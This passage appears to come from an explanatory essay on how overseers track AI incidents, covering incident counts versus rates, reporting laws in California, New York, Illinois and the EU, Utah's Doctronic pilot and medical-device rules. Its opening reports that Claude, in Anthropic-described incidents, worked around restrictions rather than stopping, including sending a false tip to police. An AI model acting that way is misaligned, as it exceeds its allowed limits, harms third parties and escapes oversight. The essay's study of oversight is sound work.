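The tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

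Nobody outside the company was well placed to catch the error, since the police had no obvious reason to connect a junk message with an AI system. An overseer who relied on complaints might never have learned of it. Regularly reading a random sample of the agents' actions would have been a better safeguard, though a small sample could easily have missed one false tip among many thousands of actions.

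The delay also means that a list with no incidents in the last two months gives overseers little reassurance if problems can take that long to surface. If the list gave both the date each incident happened and the date it was discovered, readers could see how long problems usually take to surface, and so how much of the recent record may still be incomplete.

### What the law adds to an overseer's record

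California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Overseers can use these reports to learn about rare failures they would never see in their own samples, including failures at other companies.

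But a deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident doesn't help anyone discover it sooner. The California law also focuses on serious events, such as a death or injury that results from losing control of a model, so it probably wouldn't cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could examine how hard a company looks for incidents as well as how many it has found.

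An incident count also doesn't give an error rate unless we know how many times the system could have gone wrong. Suppose one company reports four incidents in 40 million tasks and another reports two in 5 million. The second company has half as many incidents but four times the rate. Even the rates can mislead, because a company that searches its logs carefully may report more incidents than a careless one.

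The same caution applies to a record with no reported incidents. About three months into the refill pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* announced that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Even if patients and doctors had noticed and reported every incident, the rate could have been as high as 6% if the pilot had covered 50 renewals, or 0.06% if it had covered 5,000.

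Doctronic's agreement with the state is better on this point than the incident laws. Each month, the company must report how many renewals its system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. An overseer can calculate rates from those figures.

Makers of medical devices, including AI software that counts as a device, have had reporting duties for longer. In the United States, they generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the Food and Drug Administration. The agency warns that its public database of reports is not enough to work out how often a problem occurs, partly because it doesn't show how often people use each device. European Union rules also require manufacturers to report a significant rise in the frequency of less serious incidents, which they can detect only if they know how much people use the device.

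The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a track record. Providers of high-risk systems, which include much medical AI, will have to collect and analyze performance data throughout each system's lifetime. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

Organizations that use high-risk systems will also have to monitor them and retain the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. For many uses, six months is too short. If a missed tumor appears a year later, a hospital that deleted its logs after six months can't check what its system advised.
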